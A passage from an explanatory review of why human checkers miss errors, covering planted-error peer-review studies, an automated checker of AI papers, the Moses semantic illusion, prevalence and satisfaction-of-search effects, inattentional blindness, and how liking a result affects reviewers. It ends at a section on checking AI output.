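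The checker reported at least one mistake in 99.2 percent of papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. It put 54 percent of the mistakes in mathematics and formulas, 31 percent in the text, 9 percent in tables and figures, and 5 percent in cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation.

To validate the checker, the researchers reviewed all 316 mistakes it had reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83 percent. They judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The researchers drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake, so the sample was not quite typical.

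They also measured how often the checker misses errors by planting 90 in copies of five papers. The checker found 60 percent of them, ranging from 54 percent for cross-references to 67 percent for mathematics. Because it is better at finding mathematical errors, they look more common in the breakdown above than they are. Dividing each category's share by its detection rate corrects for this, and mathematics still makes up about half of the total.

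The number of errors left in published papers depends on how many the authors made as well as how many the reviewers missed. AI papers are full of formulas, so they could contain many mathematical errors even if reviewers aren't worst at catching that kind. Authors may also have introduced some of the mistakes after review.

One ICLR paper has a theorem saying that a certain neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs. The researchers refuted it with a pair of graphs that have just two unconnected nodes each. In another paper, an invalid step in an appendix undermines three of the four main theoretical results. Quite possibly, no reviewer read that appendix closely. A third paper states that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. Many graduate students could say that this is false if asked, but the sentence reads like a routine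 remark leading to something more interesting.

These cases show that false proofs can get through review, but we can't calculate what share of them do without knowing how many the reviewers stopped.

### Does it help if the error is in one place?

The explanation that checkers miss errors they can't see in a single spot is at best half right. Some evidence supports it. People find few contradictions between numbers, spreadsheet inspectors are bad at noticing missing pieces, and peer reviewers rarely ask for missing information. Two thirds of the invented migraine trial's reviewers also overlooked a conclusion that its results did not support, an error they had to compare two parts of the paper to notice.

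But most of these comparisons involve different people doing different tasks, and the explanation fits much less well within single experiments. Braz and colleagues planted two flaws that were both visible in one short piece of code, yet one had three times the detection rate of the other. Anderson's 15 errors were each in a particular cell or formula, yet their detection rates spanned 56 percentage points. The wrong subtraction in the heart-failure paper was in a single row of a table. Absence doesn't reliably predict detection either, since half of the missing trial registrations turned up during review but almost none of the missing protocols did.

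A better predictor may be whether the checker already has the right question in mind. Developers know to ask whether user input reaches the database, and medical reviewers know to ask how patients were assigned to groups. Far fewer people would think to ask whether someone can request a negative amount, or whether 18.1 percent is possible in a group of 200 patients, where each patient is half a percent. People often find an error when the question is familiar but can miss it otherwise, even when it is plainly visible. The effect of the warning in the code experiment is consistent with this. The warning reminded people to ask about security, which was enough for nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection to find it, but for very few of those who had missed the unchecked quantity.

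I would not put too much weight on this alternative, because it was drawn from the same results it explains, and it is easy to decide afterwards which questions were familiar. To test it properly, I would plant the same contradiction in two copies of a document, with the conflicting statements side by side in one and ten pages apart in the other. I would then give half of the checkers in each group a list of questions to ask. If the list made more difference than the distance, the alternative would be much more plausible.

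### A rough ranking

The table lists errors from most to least often missed by checkers. Neighbouring rows could easily swap places, because a medical student checking a journal article has a different task from a developer checking 140 lines of code. Differences within one experiment, such as the one between the two security flaws, are more reliable. The last two rows are unranked because the evidence for them includes only errors that reviewers are known to have missed, with no count of those they caught.

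| Kind of error | Example | Detection rate | Source | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission from a paper | No account of harms to patients | 3% added during review | Hopewell and colleagues | Indirect, and from 1% to 51% depending on the item |
| Inconsistency between numbers | A fall from 1546 to 1539 listed as −29.3 | 4.7% on average, at most 18% | Cole and colleagues (260 readers) | One paper, and half of the readers were students; practised searchers do much better |
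| Technical fault that leaves little trace | A number stored as text | 2–15% | Aurigemma and Panko | One spreadsheet |
| Unfamiliar security flaw | A program that accepts negative quantities | 21% | Braz and colleagues | Random assignment, but a single flaw |
| Unsupported conclusion | A migraine drug that the results don't show to work | 32% | Baxt and colleagues | One invented paper |
| Faulty method of a familiar type | Biased randomisation | About 50% | Schroter and colleagues | Three papers, all medical |
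| Wrong structure in a formula | A sum that covers the wrong cells | Mostly 51–58% | Aurigemma and Panko | Includes an omitted variable, so it conflicts with other findings on omissions |
| Familiar security flaw | SQL injection | 65% | Braz and colleagues | Random assignment, but a single flaw |
| Slip in a short formula | A typing error or wrong cell reference | Up to about 90% | Panko | Spreadsheets only; Anderson's participants did worse |
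| Invalid step in a proof | A false claim about multiplying matrices | Unranked | Bianchi and colleagues | Confirmed cases that passed review |
| Wrong fact | A dataset described as 100 times its real size | Unranked | Bianchi and colleagues | Confirmed cases that passed review |

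## Why do readers pass over a statement they know to be false?

People often accept a false statement because it resembles a true one, even when they know the truth. This may be why some errors survive peer review, such as the false claim about multiplying matrices. Psychologists call this lapse a semantic illusion and have studied it since 1981, mostly with trivia questions.

### The Moses question

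In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two". In the biblical story, Noah took the animals, so the question has no correct answer.

The experimenters had warned participants that some questions would have something wrong with them, and had shown them an example. Afterwards, the experimenters asked who took the animals on the Ark, to check whether participants knew the story. A psychologist's article in The Conversation reports that 80 percent of participants missed the error in the Moses question even though they later answered this correctly.

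The Moses question fools people unusually often, so 80 percent is not a typical rate. *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis (Büttner, 2002), tabulates two decades of these experiments. Erickson and Mattson used four such questions, and people fell for them 52 percent of the time on average. When the researchers turned the questions into statements and asked people to judge them true or false, the rate dropped to about 27 percent.

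### Close enough to match

In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations of the illusion. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how the evidence eliminated three of them.

Reder and Kusbit told some participants to take the questions literally and others to overlook any mistakes and answer the gist. The people who answered the gist were faster and made fewer errors. This is evidence against the idea that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. If they did, they should find it easier to report mistakes than to ignore them.

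People who miss the error don't seem to be skimming over the word "Moses." When the researchers showed the questions one word at a time and timed how long people spent on each word, those who missed the error spent at least as long on the false word as those who caught it.

Or people might read the question correctly but fail to recall enough of the story. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts just before the test. These participants answered faster and knew more of the answers but were no better at catching the mistakes.

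That left partial matching, the idea that people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if the overlap is large enough. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men from the Bible with a famous story involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, the overlap is too small and people spot the mistake.

The other words in the question also matter. "Animals", "each kind" and "Ark" all fit the story of Noah, so most of the sentence is right even though one word isn't. Reder and Kusbit varied the number of such related words. According to Büttner's table, people who had to take the questions literally responded correctly 62 percent of the time when there were few related words and 42 percent when there were many. The number of related words made no difference for people who only had to answer the gist.

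Partial matching is usually useful because people rarely hear a fact in the exact words they learned it in. Kamas and colleagues mention a man with an extraordinary memory who struggled to recognise faces and voices on the telephone because they kept changing.

Linguists have a similar theory called good-enough comprehension. According to the summary in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025), readers quickly form a rough idea of a sentence's meaning while a slower, more exact analysis runs alongside. The rough idea often arrives first, and the reader moves on.

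Barton and Sanford showed how rough this version can be in experiments from 1993, which Büttner also tabulates. They asked people where to bury the survivors of a plane crash, and about 60 percent noticed that survivors are alive. When they asked about the "surviving dead" instead, only 23 percent noticed anything wrong, although the two contradictory words are side by side. This is further evidence that readers can easily miss a contradiction even when they don't have to compare distant passages. Replacing the plane crash with a bicycle crash raised detection from 26–46 percent to 73–93 percent, presumably because people associate plane crashes with burials.

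Similar names can also cause the illusion. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question, although they knew Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. This happened about as often as the Moses illusion. A false name that resembled the right one in both sound and meaning fooled people even more often.

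Whether similar sound alone is enough is less clear. Büttner objects that "Armstrong" on its own fits the moon landing perfectly, so the question is partly correct. In Erickson and Mattson's test of similar-sounding names, 53 percent of people missed the error in one of the four questions, and almost nobody missed it in the other three.

### Does it help to point at the error?

Drawing people's attention to the false word mostly makes them more willing to call any question false, and does little to help them tell false questions from sound ones. Kamas and colleagues showed this by counting how often people objected to sound questions as well as how often they caught false ones.

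The participants, mostly students, answered trivia questions and had to respond "can't say" if a question contained a mistake. The researchers tried several ways to help them notice the mistakes. In one experiment, participants first studied the correct facts with the important word in capitals, as in "NOAH took two animals". In another, they looked for mistakes without having to answer the questions. In two more, the important word in each question was in capitals, such as "MOSES" in the question about the Ark. In the last experiment, participants first answered a question about something that distinguishes Moses from Noah, such as which sea Moses parted.

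The table compares each form of help with the same task without it. The last column gives *d′* calculated from the average rates.

| Help | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important word in capitals in the facts studied beforehand | 70% → 75% | 3% → 4% | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Looking for mistakes without answering | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 1.4 → 1.5 |
| Important word in capitals in the question | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 1.7 → 1.6 |
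| The same, second experiment | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| A question about what sets Moses apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 1.7 → 2.1 |

All five detection rates improved, but in the first four rows false alarms also rose and sensitivity hardly changed. Detection rates alone would therefore make every form of help appear to work.

The paper's subtitle, "Response bias not sensitivity", is slightly too strong. When Kamas and colleagues calculated each student's sensitivity with a different measure, capitals in the question improved it a little in both experiments. Still, even with the false word printed in capitals, students answered an average of a quarter of the false questions in those two experiments as if nothing were wrong.

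The question about the sea worked better, probably because it reminded students of what is particular to Moses. Capitals draw attention to everything about Moses, including what he shares with Noah. Similarly, in the code review experiment, a general warning about security helped few of those who had missed the unchecked quantity. Giving checkers the specific fact or question that exposes an error may help more than telling them where to look or to be suspicious.

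Other attempts to make people more careful have had mixed results. In a 1997 experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, people fell for the illusion 18 percent of the time when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33 percent when they stressed accuracy and speed equally. Some of this large improvement may again come from a greater readiness to object. The psychologist writing in The Conversation describes trying to protect people from false facts in short stories. Printing the important information in red made people more likely to repeat the errors in a later quiz, and so did playing the stories more slowly.

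### Expertise and hard-to-read text

Experts fall for the illusion less often in their own field, but they aren't immune. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. Another asked how many oxygen atoms water has along with its two helium atoms, which are actually hydrogen. Both groups did better in their own subject, but neither caught every error, even when the researchers printed the errors in bold and underlined them.

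A biologist surely knows that water contains hydrogen. So a checker has to recall the relevant fact at the right moment, however well they know it. This makes it more believable that qualified reviewers could miss a false statement in their own speciality, though a trivia question about water is very different from a research paper.

A more surprising claim is that people catch more errors when the text is hard to read. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), 32 students answered the Moses question in either a clear black font or a grey imitation of brush writing. With the clear font, 15 of 17 students (88 percent) answered "two", missing the error, compared with 8 of 15 (53 percent) with the grey one. A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible, although the fish swallowed Jonah. In the clear font, 47 percent missed the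 error, compared with 23 percent in the grey one.

Song and Schwarz argue that easy reading makes a text feel familiar, and that people trust their first response to familiar things. But the grey font also reduced correct answers when students had to name the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In the first experiment, 88 percent answered Switzerland when the question was in the clear font, but only 53 percent did when it was in grey. The grey font seems to have made students less willing to trust their first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

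The evidence for this effect is weak. *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, a small repeat of the first experiment, also found a significant difference between the fonts, though 18 of the 26 people who read the hard font still answered "two". Much larger studies have not supported the broader idea that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled an experiment on counterintuitive maths problems with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. The more than 7,000 people involved scored an average of 1.43 out of 3 in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one (The Learning Scientists, 2016). A large replication of a similar experiment with logic puzzles also failed, according to *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

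These were different tasks, so fonts could still affect the Moses illusion, but the evidence that they do comes from fewer than a hundred students and needs a larger test. Until then, it is too early to assume that AI-written text gets past checkers because it reads smoothly.

A small language mistake in a sentence can make readers more likely to miss a factual error. In three experiments, Hsu and Kaiser (2025, *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*) added a typing error to sentences that contained a false term, or left out a word. The extra mistake seemed to distract people from the false term, and there was no clear sign that it made them read more deeply.

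### Does catching the error take reflection?

Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition and slow, effortful reasoning. On this view, intuition answers "two", and people catch the mistake only if they stop and think. Beucler and colleagues tested this by asking people the same question twice, first under pressure and then with unlimited time.

In the first experiment, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false term. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Before each question, participants saw a grid with four crosses and had to remember where the crosses were. They had five seconds to answer. The memory task and the deadline were meant to prevent careful reasoning. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100 percent, picked out the grid they had seen, and answered the question again without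 the memory task or the deadline.

People responded correctly to 20.4 percent of the false questions under pressure and 35.9 percent when they had time to reflect. On sound questions they scored 89.1 and 92 percent, so they generally knew the facts and weren't guessing.

On average, people had already answered correctly under pressure on 46 percent of the false questions they eventually got right, so catching the error doesn't always take reflection. Reflection also often wasn't enough, since people got 79.6 percent of the false questions wrong at first and corrected only about a fifth of those with a second look and unlimited time.

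The researchers then made the first stage harder, with a four-second deadline and a more complicated pattern to remember. Correct first responses to false questions fell to 13.3 percent, but correct final responses stayed almost the same, at 34.4 percent. The share of correct final answers that had been right from the start fell to 28 percent. This drop suggests that some of the "intuitive" successes in the first experiment involved a little quick reasoning. Beucler and colleagues accept that they can't rule out all reasoning in the first stage, and there is no agreed boundary between fast and slow thinking.

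A third experiment, with 200 people, compared strong and weak impostors. Moses is a strong impostor for Noah, and Goliath, who is also biblical but less like Noah, is a weak one. With a deadline, people caught 13.5 percent of the strong impostors and 28.9 percent of the weak ones. With no deadline and instructions to "think as deeply as possible", they caught 30.1 and 47.2 percent, so they still missed more than half of the weak impostors.

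### Do people sense that something is wrong?

People who miss the error are less confident in their answers, which suggests that part of the mind may have registered it. In the pressured stage of the first experiment, people were 72.1 percent confident on average when they missed a false term and 90.3 percent confident when they correctly answered a sound question. In the second experiment, the figures were 70.7 and 87 percent.

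Beucler and colleagues conclude that intuition produces two competing responses, "two" and a sense that Moses is wrong. People give the stronger one, and they feel more doubt when the two are closer in strength. Slow reasoning can therefore start from this doubt and doesn't always have to discover the mistake from nothing.

The people who had been unsure at first were mainly those who went on to correct their answer. People who missed the error both times, and so most needed that doubt, had been only slightly less confident than people who answered sound questions correctly. In the first experiment, this difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed "don't know" answers.

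Part of the gap may also come from ignorance. Someone who has never heard of Noah may guess "two" without much confidence, and this counts as missing the error. The comparison leaves out that person's wrong guesses on sound questions. The researchers chose well-known facts, which limits the problem, but they didn't test what each participant knew.

Someone who is 72 percent confident in a wrong answer will not report a problem. A supervisor could ask reviewers how sure they are about each passage and recheck the ones they are least sure about, but would probably find mostly errors the reviewers had nearly found themselves.

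The comparison with logic puzzles may be more useful. In earlier experiments with one type of puzzle, of the answers that ended up correct, 88 percent had been correct from the start, a much higher share than with false trivia questions. Beucler and colleagues suggest that this is because a puzzle has a general rule, which people can practise until it becomes automatic. Readers can't use a general rule to work out that Moses wasn't on the Ark, so they have to search their memory for each statement. A medical reviewer can likewise make a habit of asking how the researchers assigned patients to groups, but can't have a habit for every fact that might be wrong.

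### From one sentence to twenty pages

The illusion also occurs in passages longer than a single question. Cook (2000), in *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, gave people passages in which a later phrase referred wrongly to something mentioned earlier. Judging by their reading times, people missed the mistake more often when the wrong term closely resembled the right one. They seemed to rely more on general similarity than on their memory of what the passage had said.

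Readers who set out to find false statements do better, but how much better varies widely. In a 1987 experiment that Büttner lists, people underlined false information in short paragraphs and found 69 to 80 percent of it. They did worst when the error was in a subordinate clause, where writers usually put what readers are supposed to take for granted. In the story experiments described in The Conversation, readers judged each sentence in turn and caught only about 30 percent of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70 percent.

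As a rough estimate from those two percentages, out of every 100 errors, readers caught 30, missed at least 40 that they knew enough to catch, and missed at most 30 because they didn't know the facts. So readers knew enough to catch more than half of the errors they missed. That share could easily be smaller for a research paper, because reviewers are less likely to know the facts in it than readers of a story are to know which planet is the largest.

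The detection rates from medical journals don't distinguish between the two kinds of miss. A reviewer who didn't mention the biased randomisation may have read past it, or may not have understood why it mattered. An experimenter could find out which by asking reviewers about each planted error after they hand in their reviews. The questions would need careful wording, since people who read a false statement sometimes adopt it, and a reviewer who missed an error may have come to believe it. In one experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people who had read a question with a false term gave that term as the answer to a later question 14 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people who had read the correct version.

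Trivia experiments also differ from reviewing in how common errors are and how much time people have. Often half of the questions are false, and Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, examined whether the frequency of errors affects how many people notice them. Reviewers seem to have more time. A twenty-page paper might contain 500 sentences, so the trained *BMJ* reviewers' 117 minutes would allow 14 seconds for each. People with no deadline took about 7 seconds to respond correctly to one of Beucler's false questions. But a reviewer also has to study the tables, think about the method and write the review, so can't use all 14 seconds to judge whether each sentence is true.

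Partial matching's biggest limitation is that many errors in papers don't resemble the Moses question. It plausibly explains why readers miss a wrong fact or a swapped citation, where a false term replaces a similar true one. It might also help explain why so many reviewers accepted the invented migraine trial's conclusion, if that conclusion was close to what they expected. But it doesn't explain why readers overlooked the wrong subtraction in the heart-failure paper, because nobody has the right answer in memory and the only way to find the mistake is to subtract. It also doesn't explain why readers miss omissions, where there is no false word to accept.

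## How do rarity, expectation and liking the result change what a checker sees?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, when they have just found another one, and when they are looking for something else. Reviewers also seem to find fewer errors in a paper whose result they like, though the evidence for that is weaker. Unlike the Moses illusion, these effects don't require the error to resemble the truth, so they could also explain some of the missed omissions and wrong subtractions.

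### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the targets in a search when targets are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew attention to this prevalence effect in 2005 with experiments in which people judged whether pictures contained a particular object. Laboratory searches had usually put a target in at least half of the pictures, but targets are much rarer in real screening. Only three or four in 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

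Making targets rare can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent, even though the targets are no harder to see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they saw one, with an average shift in response bias of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed. The true shift in bias may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which often means studies with weak results went unpublished.

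In one such experiment, from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 40 percent when a tenth did. Their false-alarm rate also fell, from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. These averages give a *d′* of about 2.3 for common targets and 2.4 for rare ones, while *c* rises from 0.9 to 1.5. Like Ana when she was cautious, people could tell targets from other things about as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one.

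This is sensible if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Ana's *d′* was 2.6. If half of the statements she checks are wrong, she makes the fewest total mistakes with a threshold that catches 90 percent of the errors. If only 1 percent are wrong, she makes the fewest by catching about 30 percent, because any lower threshold would add more false alarms than catches. But missing a tumour usually does far more harm than giving a healthy patient a second look.

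The same arithmetic applies to someone checking an AI system that keeps improving. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 50 percent to 1 percent and Ana adjusts her threshold in this way. In 1,000 answers, she goes from missing 50 of 500 errors to missing 7 of 10. Fewer errors get through, but her miss rate rises from 10 percent to 70 percent, and anyone who still assumes that she catches 90 percent of errors will trust her approval too much.

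People also search less thoroughly when they don't expect to find anything. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A reviewer who often meets weak statistics and almost never meets invented data might likewise be good at spotting only the weak statistics.

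One reason to expect a smaller effect in document review than in the laboratory is that some laboratory misses are just hasty key presses. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people could catch many of their misses when they could correct their last response. A reviewer who spends two hours on a paper has plenty of chances to do this.

The other is feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Peer reviewers seldom learn what they missed. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting images into categories even became more willing to report a category as it became rarer.

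Bottoms and colleagues found a prevalence effect with text. They varied how many trivia questions contained a false term, and people caught the false terms more often when they were common. This is only one study, and the higher detection rate could reflect either better sensitivity or a greater readiness to object. If the result holds for manuscripts, planted-error experiments overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real papers, most of which presumably have fewer than the 23 in Baxt's invented trial.

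Bottoms and colleagues also argue that trivia experiments understate how often people miss an error they knew enough to catch. People who overlook a false term sometimes adopt it, even if they knew the right one, so a researcher who tests their knowledge afterwards may conclude that they never knew the right term.

### After the first error

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when the same image contains a more obvious one, an effect they call satisfaction of search. It accounts for up to a third of some types of reading error, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021).

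Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, reproduced this effect using photographs of forests with faint, ghostly faces hidden in them. A scene could contain an easy face, a hard one, both or neither. The 60 participants found 58.3 percent of the hard faces when they were alone in a scene, but only 48.1 percent of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one. Among 18 radiologists, the rate fell from 68.5 to 50 percent.

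The name comes from the original explanation that people feel satisfied once they have found something and stop looking. Hollingworth's results support this explanation. Participants who had found nothing searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, while those who had found the easy face and missed the hard one searched for 12.8 seconds.

But early stopping can't be the whole explanation. In one study that Adamo and colleagues review, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one, and still missed more. In another, they had looked directly at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. Finding one target may lead people to look for others like it. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second items when the two were identical. The first find may also take up attention and memory that people need for the second.

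Something similar may happen in code review, where some of Braz's participants mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability and missed the real one. It could easily happen with manuscripts too, but the experiments with medical reviewers couldn't test for it, because everyone who read a given paper got the same errors. Reviewers who rejected those papers reported more errors than the rest, but that doesn't rule out satisfaction of search. A good reviewer could find more errors overall and still become less likely to find another after each one. A proper test would use two copies of a paper, one with an extra obvious error, and compare how often reviewers found a subtle error that was in both.

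### Errors that nobody is looking for

In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices containing the gorilla, and 12 of the 20 looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

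Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible and unexpected while concentrating on something else. Laboratory studies have shown it many times. The evidence from medicine is weaker, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which found only 14 articles with relevant experiments. Many of those used small groups or several surprises at once, so anyone who noticed one surprise had reason to look for more.

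It is hard to blame a radiologist for missing a gorilla, but another experiment in the same review is more worrying. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three of them didn't report the mass, and more experienced radiologists did no better.

Experience may help when the surprise is something the expert has learned to watch for. In a simulated traffic stop, 58 percent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers.

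In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same thing happens with written text. They gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and three minutes to read each one, list its abnormalities and suggest what to do next. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For some doctors it was "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", a normal eye examination finding in a description of bones. For others it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead."

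Only 10 of 46 doctors (22 percent) marked or mentioned the sentence about pupils, while 33 of 44 (75 percent) marked or mentioned the television quotation, a threat from a science-fiction programme. The sentence about pupils is easy to read past because it sounds like something a medical report would contain, even though a scan of someone's bones can't show how their pupils react. Some doctors may have noticed it and thought it too harmless to mention. But a quarter didn't remark on the threat either, so they were probably overlooking some things altogether.

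A reviewer's instructions could therefore affect which errors they find. Someone asked to judge whether an AI-written report answers the question may miss a false statement that doesn't affect the answer. Some developers in Braz's study noticed the security flaw only after the experimenters warned them that there was one.

### When reviewers like the result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran the best experiment on whether a paper's result affects how many errors reviewers find. They invented a trial comparing two ways of giving antibiotics around an operation, and wrote two versions of the manuscript. The positive version reported that one treatment worked better, and the other reported no difference. The versions were otherwise identical, including their five planted errors, as Science News' *Journal bias* describes. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals knew they might receive a test manuscript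 that year, but not which one it would be.

Of the five errors, the 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.41 (8 percent) in the positive version and 0.85 (17 percent) in the no-difference version. They recommended publication for 97 percent of the positive manuscripts and 80 percent of the no-difference ones. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although the section was identical in both.

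Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, had found a similar difference by accident. He sent an invented study to 75 reviewers from a journal of behavioural psychology, a field that relied heavily on rewards. The study tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it afterwards, which behaviourists strongly denied. All the reviewers read the same methods, but some read results that supported the behaviourists and others read results against them. Mahoney had overlooked a slip in the manuscript, which mentioned eight children divided into groups of three, while a table in the results showed twelve.

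Twenty-five percent of the reviewers who read results they would welcome pointed out the mistake, compared with 71 percent of those who read unwelcome results. Judging by these percentages, the groups had 12 and 14 people, so the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more reviewer in the first group had pointed out the mistake.

The groups that read ambiguous results don't fit the pattern either. Mahoney gave some of them a discussion section that favoured the behaviourists and others one that opposed them. Reviewers who read the favourable one noticed the slip more often than those who read the opposing one.

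A reviewer might also go easy on a paper because of who wrote it. Okike and colleagues (2016) sent 119 reviewers a made-up study of communication during surgery that contained five subtle errors. Sixty-two reviewers saw the names of two prominent surgeons on the manuscript, and the other 57 saw an anonymous version. MedPath's *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review* includes the researchers' prediction that the prominent names would make reviewers miss more errors.

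Seeing the authors' names made reviewers more likely to recommend acceptance (87 percent did, compared with 68 percent of those who didn't see the names), but the two groups found similar numbers of errors (Flemming, 2016, *Does author prestige influence peer review?*). Both groups found, on average, fewer than one of the five planted errors, Okike said in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016). With so few errors found, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in how many each group caught.

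| Experiment | What reviewers read | Reviewers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and colleagues | Positive result | 210 across both versions | 0.41 of 5 on average |
| Emerson and colleagues | No difference | 210 across both versions | 0.85 of 5 on average |
| Mahoney | Welcome results | 12 | 3 people noticed the slip (25%) |
| Mahoney | Unwelcome results | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Mahoney | Mixed results, welcome discussion | 13 | 7 (54%) |
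| Mahoney | Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Mahoney | No results | 14 | 5 (36%) |
| Okike and colleagues | Famous authors | 62 | Fewer than 1 of 5 on average |
| Okike and colleagues | Anonymous authors | 57 | Fewer than 1 of 5 on average |

Godlee, Gale and Martyn's experiment gives some support to the finding that authors' names don't affect error detection, because reviewers found no more flaws when the names were hidden. It gives less support to the finding that names make reviewers more generous. Reviewers were less likely to recommend rejection when they didn't know who the authors were, which is the opposite of what Okike found. However, Godlee's team hadn't chosen the authors for their fame.

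It is unclear whether reviewers who like a result notice fewer errors or just mention fewer. A reviewer may leave small mistakes out of a review that recommends publication, but list every fault to justify a rejection. Okike's result is slight evidence against this kind of selective reporting, because the reviewers of the anonymous version were harsher but listed no more of the planted errors. Either way, a supervisor who relies on the written review doesn't learn about the error.

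### What would more time or effort change?

Dozens of experiments support the prevalence effect and satisfaction of search, but nearly all used pictures. For text, the evidence that rarity matters comes from one trivia study, and the evidence for inattentional blindness comes mainly from Kates's experiment. The evidence that liking a result affects error detection comes from Emerson's trial, with weak support from an accidental error in Mahoney's study.

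More time should help most with satisfaction of search. In the forest experiment, participants who searched longer after finding an easy face found more of the hard ones, although they may also have been more careful in other ways. Changing how people search can help too. Radiologists who described aloud what they were doing missed fewer second abnormalities, and people did better in laboratory searches when the first target disappeared once found. A reviewer might get a similar benefit by correcting the first error and then rereading the document.

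Effort helps less with rare errors, because people respond to how often they expect to find one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls this low-prevalence effect stubborn. Forcing people to wait before they answer can reduce it, and so can rewarding them for rare finds, as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* shows. Some researchers add extra targets to try to make people expect them more often.

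Extra time is unlikely to prevent inattentional blindness, since half of the radiologists had looked straight at the gorilla. Knowing about the phenomenon doesn't seem to protect people either, according to earlier research that Kates and colleagues cite. Knowing what to look for does help. When Kates's team tried out their reports on colleagues and then told them to look for the inserted text, the colleagues found it readily. Hults and colleagues suggest using a second reader with a different task, who might be looking for what the first one ignores.

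Working harder doesn't obviously stop reviewers from favouring results they like. Many of Mahoney's reviewers wrote several pages, and one worked through a statistical analysis of the invented data by hand. Mahoney suggested asking reviewers to judge a study's question and methods before they see the results. That would prevent the results from swaying them, but it might not help them find more errors. Of the 14 reviewers who saw no results, 5 noticed the slip, about half the rate among those who read results they disliked. However, the reviewers who saw no results also had one less clue, because they didn't have the table.

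## Do people check AI output better than they check each other's work?

People who check AI output miss planted errors about as often as journal reviewers do, and wrong advice from an AI system can lead them into mistakes they would have avoided alone. They seem to judge a bad argument more harshly when they think an AI system, rather than a person, wrote it. This harsher judgment may not help much in practice, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong and produce more than people can read. Their errors also become rarer as the models improve, which makes each one easier to miss.

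### Doctors and AI-written drafts

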